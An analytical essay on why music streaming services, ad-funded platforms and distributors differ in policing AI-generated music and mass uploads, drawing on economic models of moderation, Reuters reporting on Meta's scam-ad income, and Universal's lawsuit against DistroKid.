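The dates only partly support the impression that Deezer and Tidal moved early and Spotify lagged. Spotify has 777 million monthly users and more than 30% of the market by Barmack's figures. Deezer was clearly first to detect and label AI tracks, but Tidal was not especially early, since it accepted AI-generated music and paid royalties on it until June 2026.

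Spotify also acted early, but against spam in general. Its 2025 filter targeted mass uploads, duplicates with altered details and tracks just long enough to earn a royalty, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ 'spammy tracks'*. These are signs of abuse whether or not AI made the song. TechCentral.ie cited the total of 75 million deletions in July 2026, as did Giella in November, but both were probably repeating the 2025 figure, not reporting a second purge.

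Spotify has been slow to treat AI music as a category. *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers* (Houghton, 2026) describes a report from one of the three major labels, obtained by the *Guardian*. The report rated Deezer the most consistent at labelling and found the same AI releases labelled on one service and unlabelled on another. When the newspaper sent examples to the services, YouTube corrected those tracks and Apple asked its suppliers to check theirs. Spotify had still not labelled the AI acts presented as human when the story came out.

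Deezer and Tidal probably receive about as many AI tracks as Spotify does, because distributors send much the same files everywhere, so the amount of screening doesn't explain the difference between the services. Spotify can spread the cost of screening over far more subscribers, and its larger pool is a more attractive target for fraud. If the cost of screening were the obstacle, Spotify should have acted first. Size may still matter because a wrongful removal from Spotify costs a musician much more than one from Tidal and is more likely to reach the newspapers.

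Dependence on the major labels doesn't explain the early moves either. All these services need the majors' catalogues, and small ones presumably have less bargaining power, so they might have moved first if the labels had pressed them hardest. But the lobbying that the *Financial Times* reported was aimed at YouTube and Spotify, and Deezer started labelling a year before the labels' public campaigns of July 2026. No public figures seem to compare the majors' share of plays at each service, so nobody outside the companies can test this explanation properly.

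Brand better explains why some services acted early. A small service can't easily beat Spotify on price or catalogue, so it has to offer something else to people who care a lot about music. Qobuz, another small service, also labels AI music and keeps it out of recommendations, and Bandcamp banned it ten months before Tidal did. Tidal was marketed for years as an artist-owned service, with Beyoncé and Rihanna among the shareholders, and Jay-Z still sits on its board. Deezer has an extra motive, since its announcements about AI music also advertise the detector it sells.

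YouTube hosts almost anything and has no reputation for human-made music to protect, so label pressure explains its actions better than brand does. A company's stake in AI products also fits the pattern, since Google and Spotify both have such products and have both stopped short of a ban, but there are too few companies to separate this from size. The safest reading is that small services moved early because it helped them sell subscriptions, and that the labels then made it harder for the large ones to delay.

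### The case for restraint

The slow services may have been right, because few people hear these tracks. If real listeners play AI tracks as rarely as Deezer's figures imply, those plays would take $200,000 to $500,000 a year from the $100 million pool, and that money would pay for music somebody chose to play or at least didn't skip. To save that sum for human musicians, a service would have to enforce a ban and deal with its mistakes. It might do better to look for fake plays, which it can catch without deciding who or what made the song. Diab gave another reason in his interview with Flynn, saying that YouTube wants to leave room for "potentially new things to grow".

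This is a good argument against an early ban but a weaker one against labels and limits on recommendations, because limits on recommendations are probably part of the reason so few people hear AI tracks on Deezer. The leaked label report found unlabelled AI tracks with millions of plays. At 0.3 cents per play, a million plays earns $3,000, which is little compared with the whole pool but more than most musicians could afford to lose.

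Delay also does more harm to royalties than to the catalogue. Tidal expects to delete 29 million tracks within a few weeks of starting, so letting them pile up for years did little lasting damage to its catalogue. But once a service has paid a fraudster, the rights holders may never get the money back. Services could reasonably wait before deleting songs, but they had much less excuse for paying royalties on suspicious plays while they decided what to do.

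## Why advertising-funded platforms tolerate mass uploads

A streaming service with a shared royalty pool can neglect abuse because the money comes out of other rights holders' royalties. Platforms such as YouTube, Facebook and TikTok may even gain from abuse until it drives away enough users or advertisers, because each extra view or advertisement brings in money.

A platform gains less from AI videos than their view counts suggest, because most of those views probably replace views of something else. Suppose AI clips come to fill 10% of viewing time on a platform, but people watch only 1% longer in total. The platform earns about 1% more, while other creators lose about 9% of their viewing time. The clips cost the platform money only when the users they drive away account for more than about 1% of viewing. Under the decision rule, the platform's losses include the users and advertisers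 it drives away but not the creators' losses.

### Users who leave and users who put up with it

Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2022), in *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, worked out when a social media platform gains by deleting its users' posts. They rank posts from 0 (mild) to 1 (extreme, such as hate speech or graphic violence), and each user has a fixed place x on that scale. Extreme users enjoy posting more, by an amount α times x. Everyone gets a value v from reading, minus a penalty for each post more extreme than their own. If the platform deletes everything above a threshold y, a user at x gets

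U(x) = αx + v − (y² − x²)/2

and joins if the result isn't negative. An advertising-funded platform earns a fixed sum per user, so it chooses the y that attracts the most users. A subscription platform sets a fee as well, and earns the fee times the number of users.

Deletion drives out the people who write extreme posts and attracts milder people who dislike reading them. The advertising platform deletes posts only if it gains more users than it loses, which happens when α is below √(2v). Its best threshold is then √(2v). The table applies the formulas to one pair of values that Liu and colleagues use as an illustration, v = 0.25 and α = 0.2:

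| Who sets the threshold | Deletes posts above | People who use the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising platform, if it deleted nothing | none | 47% |
| Advertising platform, best choice | 0.71 | 71% |
| Subscription platform, best choice | 0.41 | 41% |
| A planner who cares only about users' welfare | 0.61 | 61% |

The advertising platform polices less than a social planner would, and the subscription platform polices more, because some users dislike what they see but stay. These users bring in as much advertising money as contented users, but on the subscription platform their annoyance lowers the fee they will pay. If extreme users enjoyed posting much more (α = 0.8), the advertising platform would delete nothing, because 73% of people would use it without deletion and 71% with it.

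In a second version of the model, the detector makes mistakes. It deletes a forbidden post with probability ½ + k and a permitted one with probability ½ − k, so a higher k means better accuracy. A subscription platform always wants the most accurate detector. When users don't much mind having a post deleted, an advertising platform may prefer a less accurate detector even if the better one is free, because it lets some extreme users stay and see advertisements. Part of the proof relies on numerical calculation, but the result gives some reason to doubt platforms that blame their technology for weak moderation.

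Liu and colleagues also compared the written rules of 103 platforms. Only two did no moderation, and both relied on subscriptions. Among the rest, platforms with advertising tended to have less restrictive rules than those with subscriptions. This agrees with the model, in which subscription platforms are also more likely to do no moderation, because their fee has already put off the mildest users. Liu and colleagues don't treat the comparison as conclusive.

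The model assumes that each person both posts and reads, so the platform loses a viewer when it deletes a post. This fits mass uploads badly, because an uploader with 10,000 clips is at most one viewer. Removing that uploader would lose the platform little beyond the extra viewing that the clips attract. The model also assumes that users see every post, whereas a real platform can show AI clips mainly to people who watch them. Tolerating the clips then drives away fewer users, because the people most likely to leave see fewer of them.

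Deezer and Tidal act against AI music more strictly than YouTube does and get most of their revenue from subscriptions, which fits the model. YouTube's rule for AI songs also fits, since it leaves their advertising income untouched. Spotify doesn't fit, because it depends mostly on subscribers but has moved more slowly than Deezer or Tidal.

### Advertisers who object

A platform also needs to keep its advertisers. Madio and Quinn, in *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms*, model a platform that sets a price for advertising and removes a share m of its unsafe content, which is material that brands don't want to appear beside but that isn't clearly illegal. An advertiser earns r for each user it reaches and loses λ in reputation if all the unsafe content stays up. Users gain or lose φ from the same content, and they dislike advertisements.

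Removing unsafe content makes the platform safer for brands but also changes the size of its audience. If users dislike the content too, both effects favour removal. If they like it, the platform has to trade brand safety against audience size, and it removes nothing when an advertiser's reputational loss (λ) is no greater than what the advertiser earns from the users the content attracts (r times φ).

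Madio and Quinn plot how much unsafe content a platform removes as λ, advertisers' losses from that content, rises. In one example, where users mildly like the content and moderation is fairly expensive, the platform removes nothing until λ reaches 0.045. It removes about 3% of unsafe content when λ is 0.1 and 10% when λ is 0.3. It never removes more than about 13%, and beyond a certain point it removes less as λ rises, because winning advertisers back costs too much. The units are arbitrary, but in this example mild discomfort among advertisers does little to increase moderation.

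Most AI video probably causes advertisers only mild discomfort. A car maker has little to fear from its ad appearing next to an AI-generated kitten video, which many people enjoy. Impersonations and fabricated news embarrass advertisers more, so on this reasoning a platform would remove those and leave the kitten videos up. Advertisers can force a change when they are embarrassed enough. Madio and Quinn cite the "Adpocalypse", when major brands left YouTube over unsafe content and YouTube tightened its rules. Some creators responded by putting more effort into Patreon, where fans pay them directly.

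In the model, a platform can also remove more than a planner would, if users hardly care about the content but advertisers lose a lot from it. Some remedies backfire. A tax on advertising revenue reduces moderation because the platform keeps less of what moderation earns, and competition for users tends to make the rules laxer. If a regulator imposes stricter moderation, more advertisers join, and users may be worse off because they see more advertisements.

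Madio and Quinn assume a fixed amount of content, so uploaders in their model can't respond to lax enforcement by publishing more. They also assume honest advertisers. Advertisers normally restrain the platform, but those running scams benefit from lax enforcement, and their spending gives the platform a reason to allow it. Honest advertisers pay more because they bid against the scammers for space, but the extra money goes to the platform.

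### Meta's income from scam advertisements

The most detailed evidence comes from internal documents at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Reuters published a series on them in November and December 2025, and the Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the articles. In late 2024 Meta expected to earn 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, from advertisements for scams and banned goods. About $7 billion a year came from "higher risk" scam advertisements, those with clear signs of fraud. Meta showed these about 15 billion times a day.

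Some of these advertisements used deepfakes, and Japanese regulators complained about celebrity endorsements that scammers had made with AI. Reuters did not report what share of the advertisements used AI, so the documents are mainly evidence of how a platform treats abuse that earns it money.

Meta's software estimated the probability that each advertiser was a fraud, and Meta banned only those at 95% or above. That cut-off makes sense for a company that considers banning one honest advertiser 19 times as bad as keeping one fraudster (0.95 divided by 0.05), but the fraudster's victims would presumably choose a lower one. A small advertiser had to collect at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, and some big spenders could collect more than 500 before being blocked.

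Suspected scammers below the cut-off had to pay more to win Meta's advertising auctions. These "penalty bids" raise c in the uploader's profit equation, so they should discourage some scams. But Meta kept the extra money, which offset part of the revenue it lost from selling fewer scam advertisements.

According to another document, in the first half of 2025 the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. In the same documents, Meta put its income from scam advertisements with "higher legal risk" at $3.5 billion every six months, so the team could have stopped only about 4% of it, even if it never blocked an honest advertiser by mistake. The manager in charge noted that the limit covered honest advertisements as well as scams, so revenue lost by correctly blocking a scam counted towards it just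 as revenue lost by mistake did.

Meta's record with Chinese advertisers suggests that it could have done more to stop banned ads. These advertisers spent over $18 billion with Meta in 2024, and the company calculated that about 19% of this paid for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned material. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. After a change of strategy and input from Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, Meta disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. At 2024 sales, the difference between 19% and 9% is about $1.8 billion a year in revenue.

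Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the documents gave "a selective view". He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but wouldn't give a corrected figure. He said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, that the China team was always temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere. Stone also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025.

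The fall in reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who get no answer may stop reporting. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of users' valid reports about scam messages. Meta's planned cuts are better evidence in its favour. It aimed to reduce the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. Based on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, the full reduction would cost about $7 billion a year. Meta wouldn't plan that if it cared only about next quarter's income, although the documents also describe a strategy of concentrating on countries where regulators were about to act.

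Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, and according to one document, its income from the riskier scam advertisements almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. It also declined to spend about $2 billion on checking every advertiser's identity. Tolerating the advertisements and declining the checks both follow from the decision rule if fines are the company's main loss.

Advertising income gives platforms a reason to tolerate abuse, but managers still decide how much to allow, and companies that sell advertising differ in how strict they are. An internal Meta review in April 2025 concluded that scams were easier to advertise on Meta's platforms than on Google, and a consultancy that Meta hired to study its Chinese business found TikTok stricter than Meta as well.

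### Lawsuits and a possible European fine

Since the Reuters articles appeared, scam advertisements have become more likely to cost Meta more than it expected. The US Virgin Islands sued in December 2025, and the Consumer Federation of America, a consumer group, followed in April 2026. Santa Clara County in California sued in May, accusing Meta of making about $7 billion a year from such advertisements (Wagner, 2026). In October Rhode Island became the first US state to bring a scams case (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). The state is seeking a penalty for each violation, the return of Meta's profits from the advertisements, and a court-appointed monitor.

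Courts and regulators in Europe have also acted. In September a German court held that Meta can be liable for fake investment advertisements that other people place, according to The News International's *Meta hit by German court ruling over fake ads* (2026). On 3 December the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission criticised Meta for not properly assessing AI-made impersonations of public figures and for failing to detect fake accounts that post scam advertisements in bulk, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta "firmly" rejected the finding, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026).

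The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover. Based on 2024 revenue, that would be about $9.9 billion, nearly ten times what Meta expected to pay but only about 17 months' income from the "higher risk" advertisements. A US case on another subject may worry the company more. In October a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion for misleading users about privacy and hate speech (Stan, 2026, *Meta to pay $25B in New Mexico case over misleading Facebook users*). The jury had counted 43 million violations, so the penalty was about $580 each. Meta plans to appeal. If Rhode Island won on similar terms, the penalty would grow with the number of violations, making volume expensive for the platform as well as profitable.

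### Platforms that supply the tools and pay for views

Platforms also supply some of the software that makes synthetic media. In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters tested Meta's controls with advertisements promising an implausible return of 10% a week. Meta's Advantage+ software suggested ten AI variants, some with AI-generated people, and proposed new text about "our proven system". Horwitz refused the variants because they made false claims. The original advertisements still ran, and more than 20,000 people saw them. Stanciuc notes that Rhode Island alleges such tools sometimes helped scammers.

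AI generation tools give a platform at least two reasons to police synthetic media lightly. Advertisers who use them to test many versions of an advertisement can find the ones that work and may then spend more. A platform that encourages its users to generate videos cannot easily treat AI use as a sign of abuse, and the same is true of music services with their own AI products. Meta was also spending heavily on AI, with planned capital expenditure of up to $72 billion for 2025, and Zuckerberg told investors that the advertising business could pay for it.

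Most platforms' written rules do not restrict what AI content can earn. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined the policy pages of 40 popular social platforms, collected between April and June 2025. Just over two thirds had explicit rules on AI content. Most of these extended existing bans to AI material or dealt with disclosure and labels. Fewer platforms, mainly those for creative work and sharing knowledge, restricted what AI content could earn. Some had separate rules for the output of their own generators. Many platforms have introduced such tools, including TikTok with AI Alive. The study covers written policies, not enforcement, and predates the changes of 2026.

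A platform that pays creators a share of advertising income rewards volume, because each extra video is another chance of a hit and the platform pays nothing for those that fail. Meta similarly pays the Chinese agencies that sell its advertising a commission of roughly 10% of what their clients spend. In early 2025 it began paying less to agencies that brought in too many scams, but Reuters found little sign that many had changed their behaviour.

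In *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026) model a platform that splits revenue with creators. They put the platform's share at 30% to 45% for companies such as YouTube. Creators decide whether to use AI and whether to disclose it. Viewers value labelled AI work less, and they think less of a creator whom the platform catches hiding AI use. The platform chooses how strictly to enforce its disclosure rule.

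As AI content gets better, the platform's most profitable policy changes from strict deterrence to catching only some offenders, and finally to giving up enforcement. This happens because a label lowers the value of content that would otherwise earn the platform good money. Requiring disclosure is profitable for the platform only when AI content is fairly good and saves a fair amount of work, but neither advantage is overwhelming. Even then, creators as a group are worse off, because they bear the burden of complying and of viewers' distrust.

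Each creator in this model makes exactly one item, so it captures the quality of AI content but not mass uploads or the clutter that might drive viewers away. It does suggest that improvements in AI video will weaken a platform's motive to police it, even if human creators lose more of their audience as a result.

### How much synthetic video reaches people

Gao and colleagues cite research that found a sharp rise in AI-written posts on Medium, Quora and Reddit after the launch of ChatGPT. There is much less data on AI-generated video than on AI-generated music. Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software, ran the best-known test of a video feed. In 2025 it opened a new YouTube account and classed 104 of the first 500 Shorts (YouTube's short vertical videos) it was shown, about a fifth, as AI-generated.

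Kapwing also checked the 100 most popular channels in each country, about 15,000 in total, and found that 278 of them, under 2%, published nothing but low-quality AI video. Together they had about 63 billion views. Because such channels are a small minority, the large share in the new account's feed may reflect what YouTube shows new users more than what regular users watch. Kapwing judged the videos itself and ran the feed test on only one account. Feeds from a panel of ordinary users would be better evidence, but collecting them would require either the platforms' cooperation or many volunteers.

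These figures predate YouTube's campaign against low-quality AI content. In January 2026 Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief executive, made reducing the spread of such content a priority for the year and planned to build on the systems YouTube already used against spam and clickbait. Meta also took some action in April, when it sued advertisers who had impersonated celebrities, according to The Next Web's *Santa Clara County sues Meta over scam ads on Facebook and Instagram*.

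This is evidence against the idea that advertising-funded platforms will tolerate any upload. It also fits Liu and colleagues' model, which implies that a platform afraid of losing viewers will remove the worst material and keep what people will watch. Mohan was targeting low-quality content rather than AI itself, and in the same letter he reported that more than a million channels a day had used YouTube's own AI creation tools in December.

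YouTube doesn't appear to have published the share of views that went to AI videos before and after the campaign, so outsiders can't easily judge the campaign's effect. Repeating Kapwing's test with a few dozen new accounts in different countries would give a rough answer at little cost.

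## Distributors that earn from the uploaders they screen

Unlike advertising-funded platforms, which earn money from the people who watch mass uploads, distributors earn it from the uploaders themselves. Many distributors charge independent musicians an annual fee, as Gouveia explains in *The AI Purge Has Begun* (2026), and the fee often covers unlimited uploads. Extra songs are then free to upload, and a mass uploader is a paying customer like any other.

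Universal Music Group, the largest record company, described some of these customers when it sued the distributor DistroKid in September 2026. One account, Lofi Chill, released 4,562 tracks in 12 months, or about 12 a day (Schwarzkopp, 2026, *Universal Music Group verklagt DistroKid*). At the $25 a year assumed in the break-even example, that account would pay about half a cent a track, compared with $2.50 for a musician who releases ten songs a year.

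Distributors earn more from high-volume uploaders when they charge for each release or keep a share of the royalties. At $1 a track, Lofi Chill would have paid $4,562. A distributor that kept 10% of royalties would have made about $800,000 from Michael Smith if it had handled all of the $8 million he agreed to forfeit. A distributor that charges a flat fee has less reason to want more songs, but it still loses the fee if it closes an account, and it has to pay for any screening. Fake plays and clutter harm streaming services and other musicians much more than they harm the distributor.

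### Why a strict distributor loses customers

Suppose two distributors each have 100,000 customers who pay $25 a year, and 5,000 customers of each are mass uploaders. One of them starts to screen, at a cost of $2 per customer. Its mass uploaders all move to the other distributor, and so do 2% of its honest customers, who dislike the extra checks and delays. The numbers are invented, but they show the problem:

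| Policies | The strict distributor earns | The lax distributor earns | Mass uploaders still served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both lax | | $2.50 million each | 10,000 |
| One strict, one lax | $2.14 million | $2.67 million | 10,000 |
| Both strict | $2.19 million each | | none |

If only one of the two distributors is strict, it loses about 14% of its income and stops no abuse. If both are strict, the abuse ends, but either could earn about $490,000 more by relaxing its rules. Neither has a reason to tighten its rules first, and an agreement between them would be hard to keep.

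Most of the strict distributor's loss comes from the cost of screening and from honest customers who leave. Only about a third is the fees it no longer collects from mass uploaders. A distributor could therefore be lax without wanting the abusers' money.

An outside penalty can change this. In the example, a distributor is better off being strict, whatever its rival does, if the penalty for being lax is more than about $72 a year per mass uploader.

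### One very large distributor and dozens of small ones

DistroKid handles an estimated 30% to 40% of all new music, according to Houghton (2026) in *DistroKid Takedown Wave Hits Indie Artists After UMG Lawsuit*. Universal alleges that DistroKid supplies more than 50% of weekly releases at one large streaming service, which received nearly 12 million tracks from DistroKid in six months, or about 66,000 a day. Houghton puts DistroKid's daily volume at about 35,000 tracks, which may be an older figure.

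DistroKid's share of AI music may be higher still. According to Schwarzkopp, 75.8% of the 1,551 AI songs submitted in early 2026 to SIQA, which runs charts for AI music, had come through DistroKid. If DistroKid delivers half of what a service receives, and half of all deliveries are AI-generated, a 76% share of the AI tracks would mean that 76% of DistroKid's deliveries were AI-generated, compared with 24% of everyone else's. But the figure is a poor guide to mass uploads, because people who enter a chart want an audience and may choose distributors differently from people who upload thousands of songs and never promote them.

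The rest of the market is split among better-known firms such as TuneCore, CD Baby, UnitedMasters, Amuse and Symphonic, and dozens of smaller ones. Universal owns several distributors, including CD Baby and FUGA, so it competes with the company it is suing.

### Fines, delivery rules and shared data

Streaming services can make distributors pay for some of the harm. Spotify fines them for each track with flagrant artificial streaming, and Apple Music also imposes financial penalties. *Streaming Manipulation Guidance for Members*, from IMPALA, a trade body for European independent labels, describes a test in which a label bought artificial streams. Spotify detected and removed them. Under its newer rules, Spotify would also fine the label's distributor.

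A single $10 fine on a track would have taken more than 40% of what Smith's average song earned, which was about $24 from about 8,000 plays over the whole scheme. Uploading more songs doesn't dilute a per-track fine. A fraudster could reduce the fines by putting more plays on fewer songs, but those songs would be easier to notice.

If the distributor can deduct the fine from the uploader's royalties, the fine deters the uploader and costs the distributor almost nothing. If the uploader has already withdrawn the royalties, the distributor pays. At $10 a track, eight such fines per mass uploader would be enough to make strict screening worthwhile in the example above. Fines therefore also give distributors a reason to delay paying out royalties.

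Fines for artificial streaming don't apply to most mass uploads, because a track needs plays to be fined and nearly all the AI tracks that Tidal tagged had none, real or fake. These fines can also hurt innocent people. IMPALA warns that fraudsters' bots play legitimate tracks to look like normal listeners, that some musicians pay for promotion without knowing that the promoter uses bots, and that services sometimes penalise tracks by mistake.

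Services also set rules for what distributors may deliver. Spotify, for instance, has a minimum length for some recordings of rain, white noise and similar sounds, which uploaders used to cut into short pieces so that each would earn a royalty. This rule is cheap to enforce because software can measure the length of a track, but it addresses only this one practice.

Distributors also share information about suspected fraud through the Music Fights Fraud Alliance, since someone challenged by one distributor can carry on through others, as Smith did. The alliance's *Recommendations on Fraud Mitigation for the Digital Music Industry*, published in June 2026, are voluntary. They call for identity checks modelled on those of banks, holds on payouts, contracts that let distributors recover royalties from fake plays, and a fair chance for customers to contest penalties.

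Little is known about how well these measures work. Neither Spotify nor Apple seems to have published the amount of artificial streaming before and after its penalties began, and even the current level is disputed. IMPALA cites an estimate by Beatdapp, a company that sells fraud detection, that about 10% of all streams are artificial. That is at least 20 times Apple's figure for its own service. With estimates this far apart, outsiders couldn't detect a modest improvement.

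Universal's lawsuit contains one piece of evidence against relying on shared data. Universal alleges that DistroKid, a founding member of the alliance, kept distributing tracks from an account called Lounge Ibiza Cafè after their identifying codes were reported to the alliance for streaming fraud. If that is true, DistroKid either missed the warning or ignored it.

### An AI single on a real band's page

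On 10 September 2026 a single called "Riding High" appeared on the verified Spotify page of Lathe of Heaven, a Brooklyn punk band that had nothing to do with it. Emanuel Maiberg, a reporter at the technology news site 404 Media, had made the song with the AI generator Udio and released it under the band's name to test the system. It also appeared on the band's Apple Music, Tidal and Amazon Music pages, as Maiberg (2026) describes in *I Hijacked a Real Artist's Spotify with AI Music*.

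No step between the upload and the four pages confirmed that the band had agreed to the release. Detecting AI would not have fixed this, because the same trick would work with a human recording, though AI makes the trick much cheaper.

This scam also avoids the fines, because the plays come from the band's own fans and the scammer doesn't need bots. It also raises p, the chance in the profit equation that an item earns something. A low p is the main weakness of ordinary mass uploading.

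Maiberg found that neither the streaming services nor the distributors were taking responsibility, although the loophole had existed for years. A service can argue that the distributor should know its own customers, and a distributor can argue that the service decides which page a song appears on. A single test can't show how often such attempts fail, but this one worked on all four services, which suggests that the gap is not one company's oversight.

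### Universal v. DistroKid

Four days after the fake single appeared, IFPI, the recording industry's international trade body, launched the Streaming Integrity Initiative. Distributors that join promise to verify uploaders' identities and rights, check recordings before release, investigate suspicious plays, share data where the law allows, and audit their own systems. Supporters include all three major labels, several distributors they own, and independent distributors such as Symphonic and Ditto Music (Houghton, 2026, *IFPI unites CD Baby, Sony, UMG & More To Fight AI Streams*). DistroKid, TuneCore and its parent Believe, UnitedMasters, Amuse and TikTok's SoundOn were not on the list. Some of these companies belong to the Music Fights Fraud Alliance, so their absence doesn't prove that they are lax, but the new rules didn't cover the largest distributor.

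Universal sued DistroKid the next day, 15 September, in the federal court in Delaware, and called the company an "AI-slop pipeline", as Law360 reported in *UMG Says DistroKid Is Copyright-Infringing 'AI-Slop Pipeline'*. Four of the suit's five claims accuse DistroKid of infringing copyright itself or, failing that, of being liable for its customers' infringement, with separate claims for recordings made before 1972 and for later ones. The fifth is for deceptive trade practices under Delaware law.

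The copyright claims are mostly about altered copies, such as sped-up or slowed-down versions of famous songs and long mixes containing unlicensed excerpts. Universal says it has found nearly 2,000 infringing recordings and listed 1,000 of them with the complaint. It also alleges that when YouTube, Meta or TikTok reported a conflict over a recording, DistroKid sometimes gave up its claim there but left the same recording on other services.

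Universal's deception claim is that DistroKid presents its releases as human-made and authorised, and promises to keep out mass-generated spam, but does the opposite. It cites two more accounts, Chill Flow Radio and Mellow Vibes Radio, which released 1,901 and 1,615 tracks in a year. By Universal's analysis, more than 97% of the recordings on each were unedited output from Suno. Universal says it doesn't object to AI music that is clearly labelled.

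Because of this division, the case may not settle what distributors owe the public. A court could award Universal damages for every altered recording without deciding whether DistroKid has to screen for AI. Universal could also win its deception claim and leave DistroKid free to carry the same songs, as long as DistroKid described them honestly.

For the 1,000 listed recordings, damages could reach $150 million if the court found wilful infringement. The usual range is $750 to $30,000 a recording, or $750,000 to $30 million in total. In July the private equity firm CVC had agreed to buy a majority of DistroKid in a deal that valued it at $2 billion. The $150 million maximum is 7.5% of that. Universal says it expects to find thousands more such recordings.

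### The October removals

According to Dylan Smith's *DistroKid Extends Reply Deadline, Pulls Tracks Amid UMG Suit* (2026), DistroKid obtained more time to reply to UMG's lawsuit and meanwhile began removing tracks from streaming services. Josh Sahunta, a singer-songwriter in Nashville, learned that his 2022 album was gone when a friend asked why he had taken it down. DistroKid had also frozen his royalties. Its support staff eventually told him that the album, which he had written and recorded himself, had been flagged for copyright infringement, but not which recording he had supposedly copied or who had complained (ROMBO Magazine's *DistroKid Removes Independent Artists' Albums Amid UMG Copyright Suit* (2026)).

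Another musician, McGwire, lost six songs. He said DistroKid removed one for sampling a song that came out two years after his own. Other artists reported losing cover versions they were paying to license through DistroKid, and recordings old enough to be out of copyright. Many notices named only Universal Music Group and gave no way to dispute the decision, according to Houghton's report on the removals.

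Amanda Ferri, DistroKid's vice president of artist services, said the company had removed "a very small number of recordings" in response to Universal's claims and regretted the disruption. She gave no figure. In a catalogue of more than 20 million tracks, one in 10,000 would be 2,000 recordings, about as many as Universal says it has found.

The mistaken removals seem to have come from matching recordings to the wrong owners, or from accepting a large company's claims without checking them. Sahunta and McGwire both faced accusations of copying, and DistroKid attributed the removals to Universal's claims, not to an AI detector. Gouveia called the removals an "AI purge" and blamed software that can't tell who is human, but that explanation doesn't fit the known cases well, and more accurate AI detection would not have helped these musicians.

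Since the lawsuit, DistroKid may owe between $750 and $150,000 for keeping an infringing song, while removing an honest musician's song risks losing a $25 subscription. If a company considered only its own money and expected Universal to sue over every infringing song, it would remove any song with more than about a 3% chance of infringing at the lowest damages, or a 1 in 6,000 chance at the highest. By comparison, Meta, which earned money from its suspect advertisers, waited until it was 95% sure before acting against them.

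The October removals are therefore some of the best evidence that a distributor can act quickly when it bears the loss. They also show what happens when it doesn't have to bear the cost of its errors. Jesse Cannon, a producer and music marketer, told The Verge that former DistroKid employees had described customer service there as "a waste of profits" because the company's market share was so high. His account is second-hand, but it is consistent with what the decision rule predicts.

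Later in October, Universal and Sony asked a federal court in Manhattan to make DistroKid hand over data for their separate case against Suno. They want to know how many tracks DistroKid's AI detection software analysed each month, how many it flagged, and how much those songs earned (Houghton, 2026, *UMG, Sony Sue DistroKid To Reveal Scale Of Suno, AI Music*). DistroKid said it would cooperate with the legal process. These would be the first public figures from inside a large distributor, and they could show how much AI music DistroKid knew it was delivering.

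### DistroKid's defence

On 4 December DistroKid asked the Delaware court to dismiss Universal's suit. It said that Universal had sued "to hobble DistroKid's superior value proposition" and that the claim of inadequate filtering was "flat-out wrong", according to *DistroKid moves to dismiss Universal Music's AI slop suit* (Boles, 2026). DistroKid argued that, out of tens of millions of recordings, Universal had cited only five cases in which DistroKid kept distributing tracks that streaming services had not flagged. It also argued that Universal's own distributors would face the same objections.

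The low proportion may understate the problem, because Universal could only count what it looked for. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case normally takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, so an argument about how common the problem is belongs after both sides have seen the evidence.

DistroKid charges a flat fee, so extra uploads don't earn it anything, and it says it has no reason to welcome bad actors. How far this is true depends on who uploads the AI songs. At the rate Universal alleges, DistroKid delivers about 24 million tracks a year. If accounts with 2,000 tracks each supplied half of them, there would be 6,000 such accounts, paying $150,000 a year in total. Four million users paying $25 each would bring in about $100 million, so DistroKid could close all 6,000 accounts and lose about 0.15% of its fees. If hobbyists with 20 songs each supplied the same number of tracks,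 there would be 600,000 of them, paying $15 million, or about 15% of its fees. DistroKid's argument is therefore strongest for high-volume accounts, which are the ones Universal chose as examples.

Universal argues that volume helps DistroKid grow and raises its valuation. DistroKid does advertise its share of new releases, and an unplayed song counts towards that share as much as a hit. But a buyer paying $2 billion would presumably look at subscriptions before the number of tracks. The cost of checking uploads and the risk of losing honest customers explain lax screening better than either side's account of the motives.

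DistroKid also argued that Universal, with about 35% of the recorded-music market, gains more from inflated streams than a distributor does. The Smith case suggests otherwise. If all of his $1.3 million in debit-card spending went on subscriptions and 70% of it reached the royalty pools, a label with 35% of genuine plays would have received about $320,000 of it but lost about $2.8 million, its share of the $8 million Smith took out.

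Universal has until 15 January 2027 to reply, and DistroKid's answering brief is due on 5 February.

### The earlier suit against Believe and TuneCore

Universal had tried something similar in November 2024, when it joined the music companies ABKCO and Concord in suing Believe and its subsidiary TuneCore in a New York federal court for at least $500 million. They accused Believe of "industrial-scale copyright infringement", partly through altered versions of popular recordings, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG sues Believe and TuneCore for $500 million, alleging 'industrial-scale copyright infringement'*.

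The parties settled in April 2026 without disclosing the terms. Neither publicly committed to changing how Believe or TuneCore screens uploads, according to *Universal Music Group and Believe Quietly Settled the $500 Million TuneCore Copyright* by Unchained Music, a distributor with its own interest in the subject. The settlement may include private promises about screening, but five months later neither Believe nor TuneCore was among the supporters of the Streaming Integrity Initiative.

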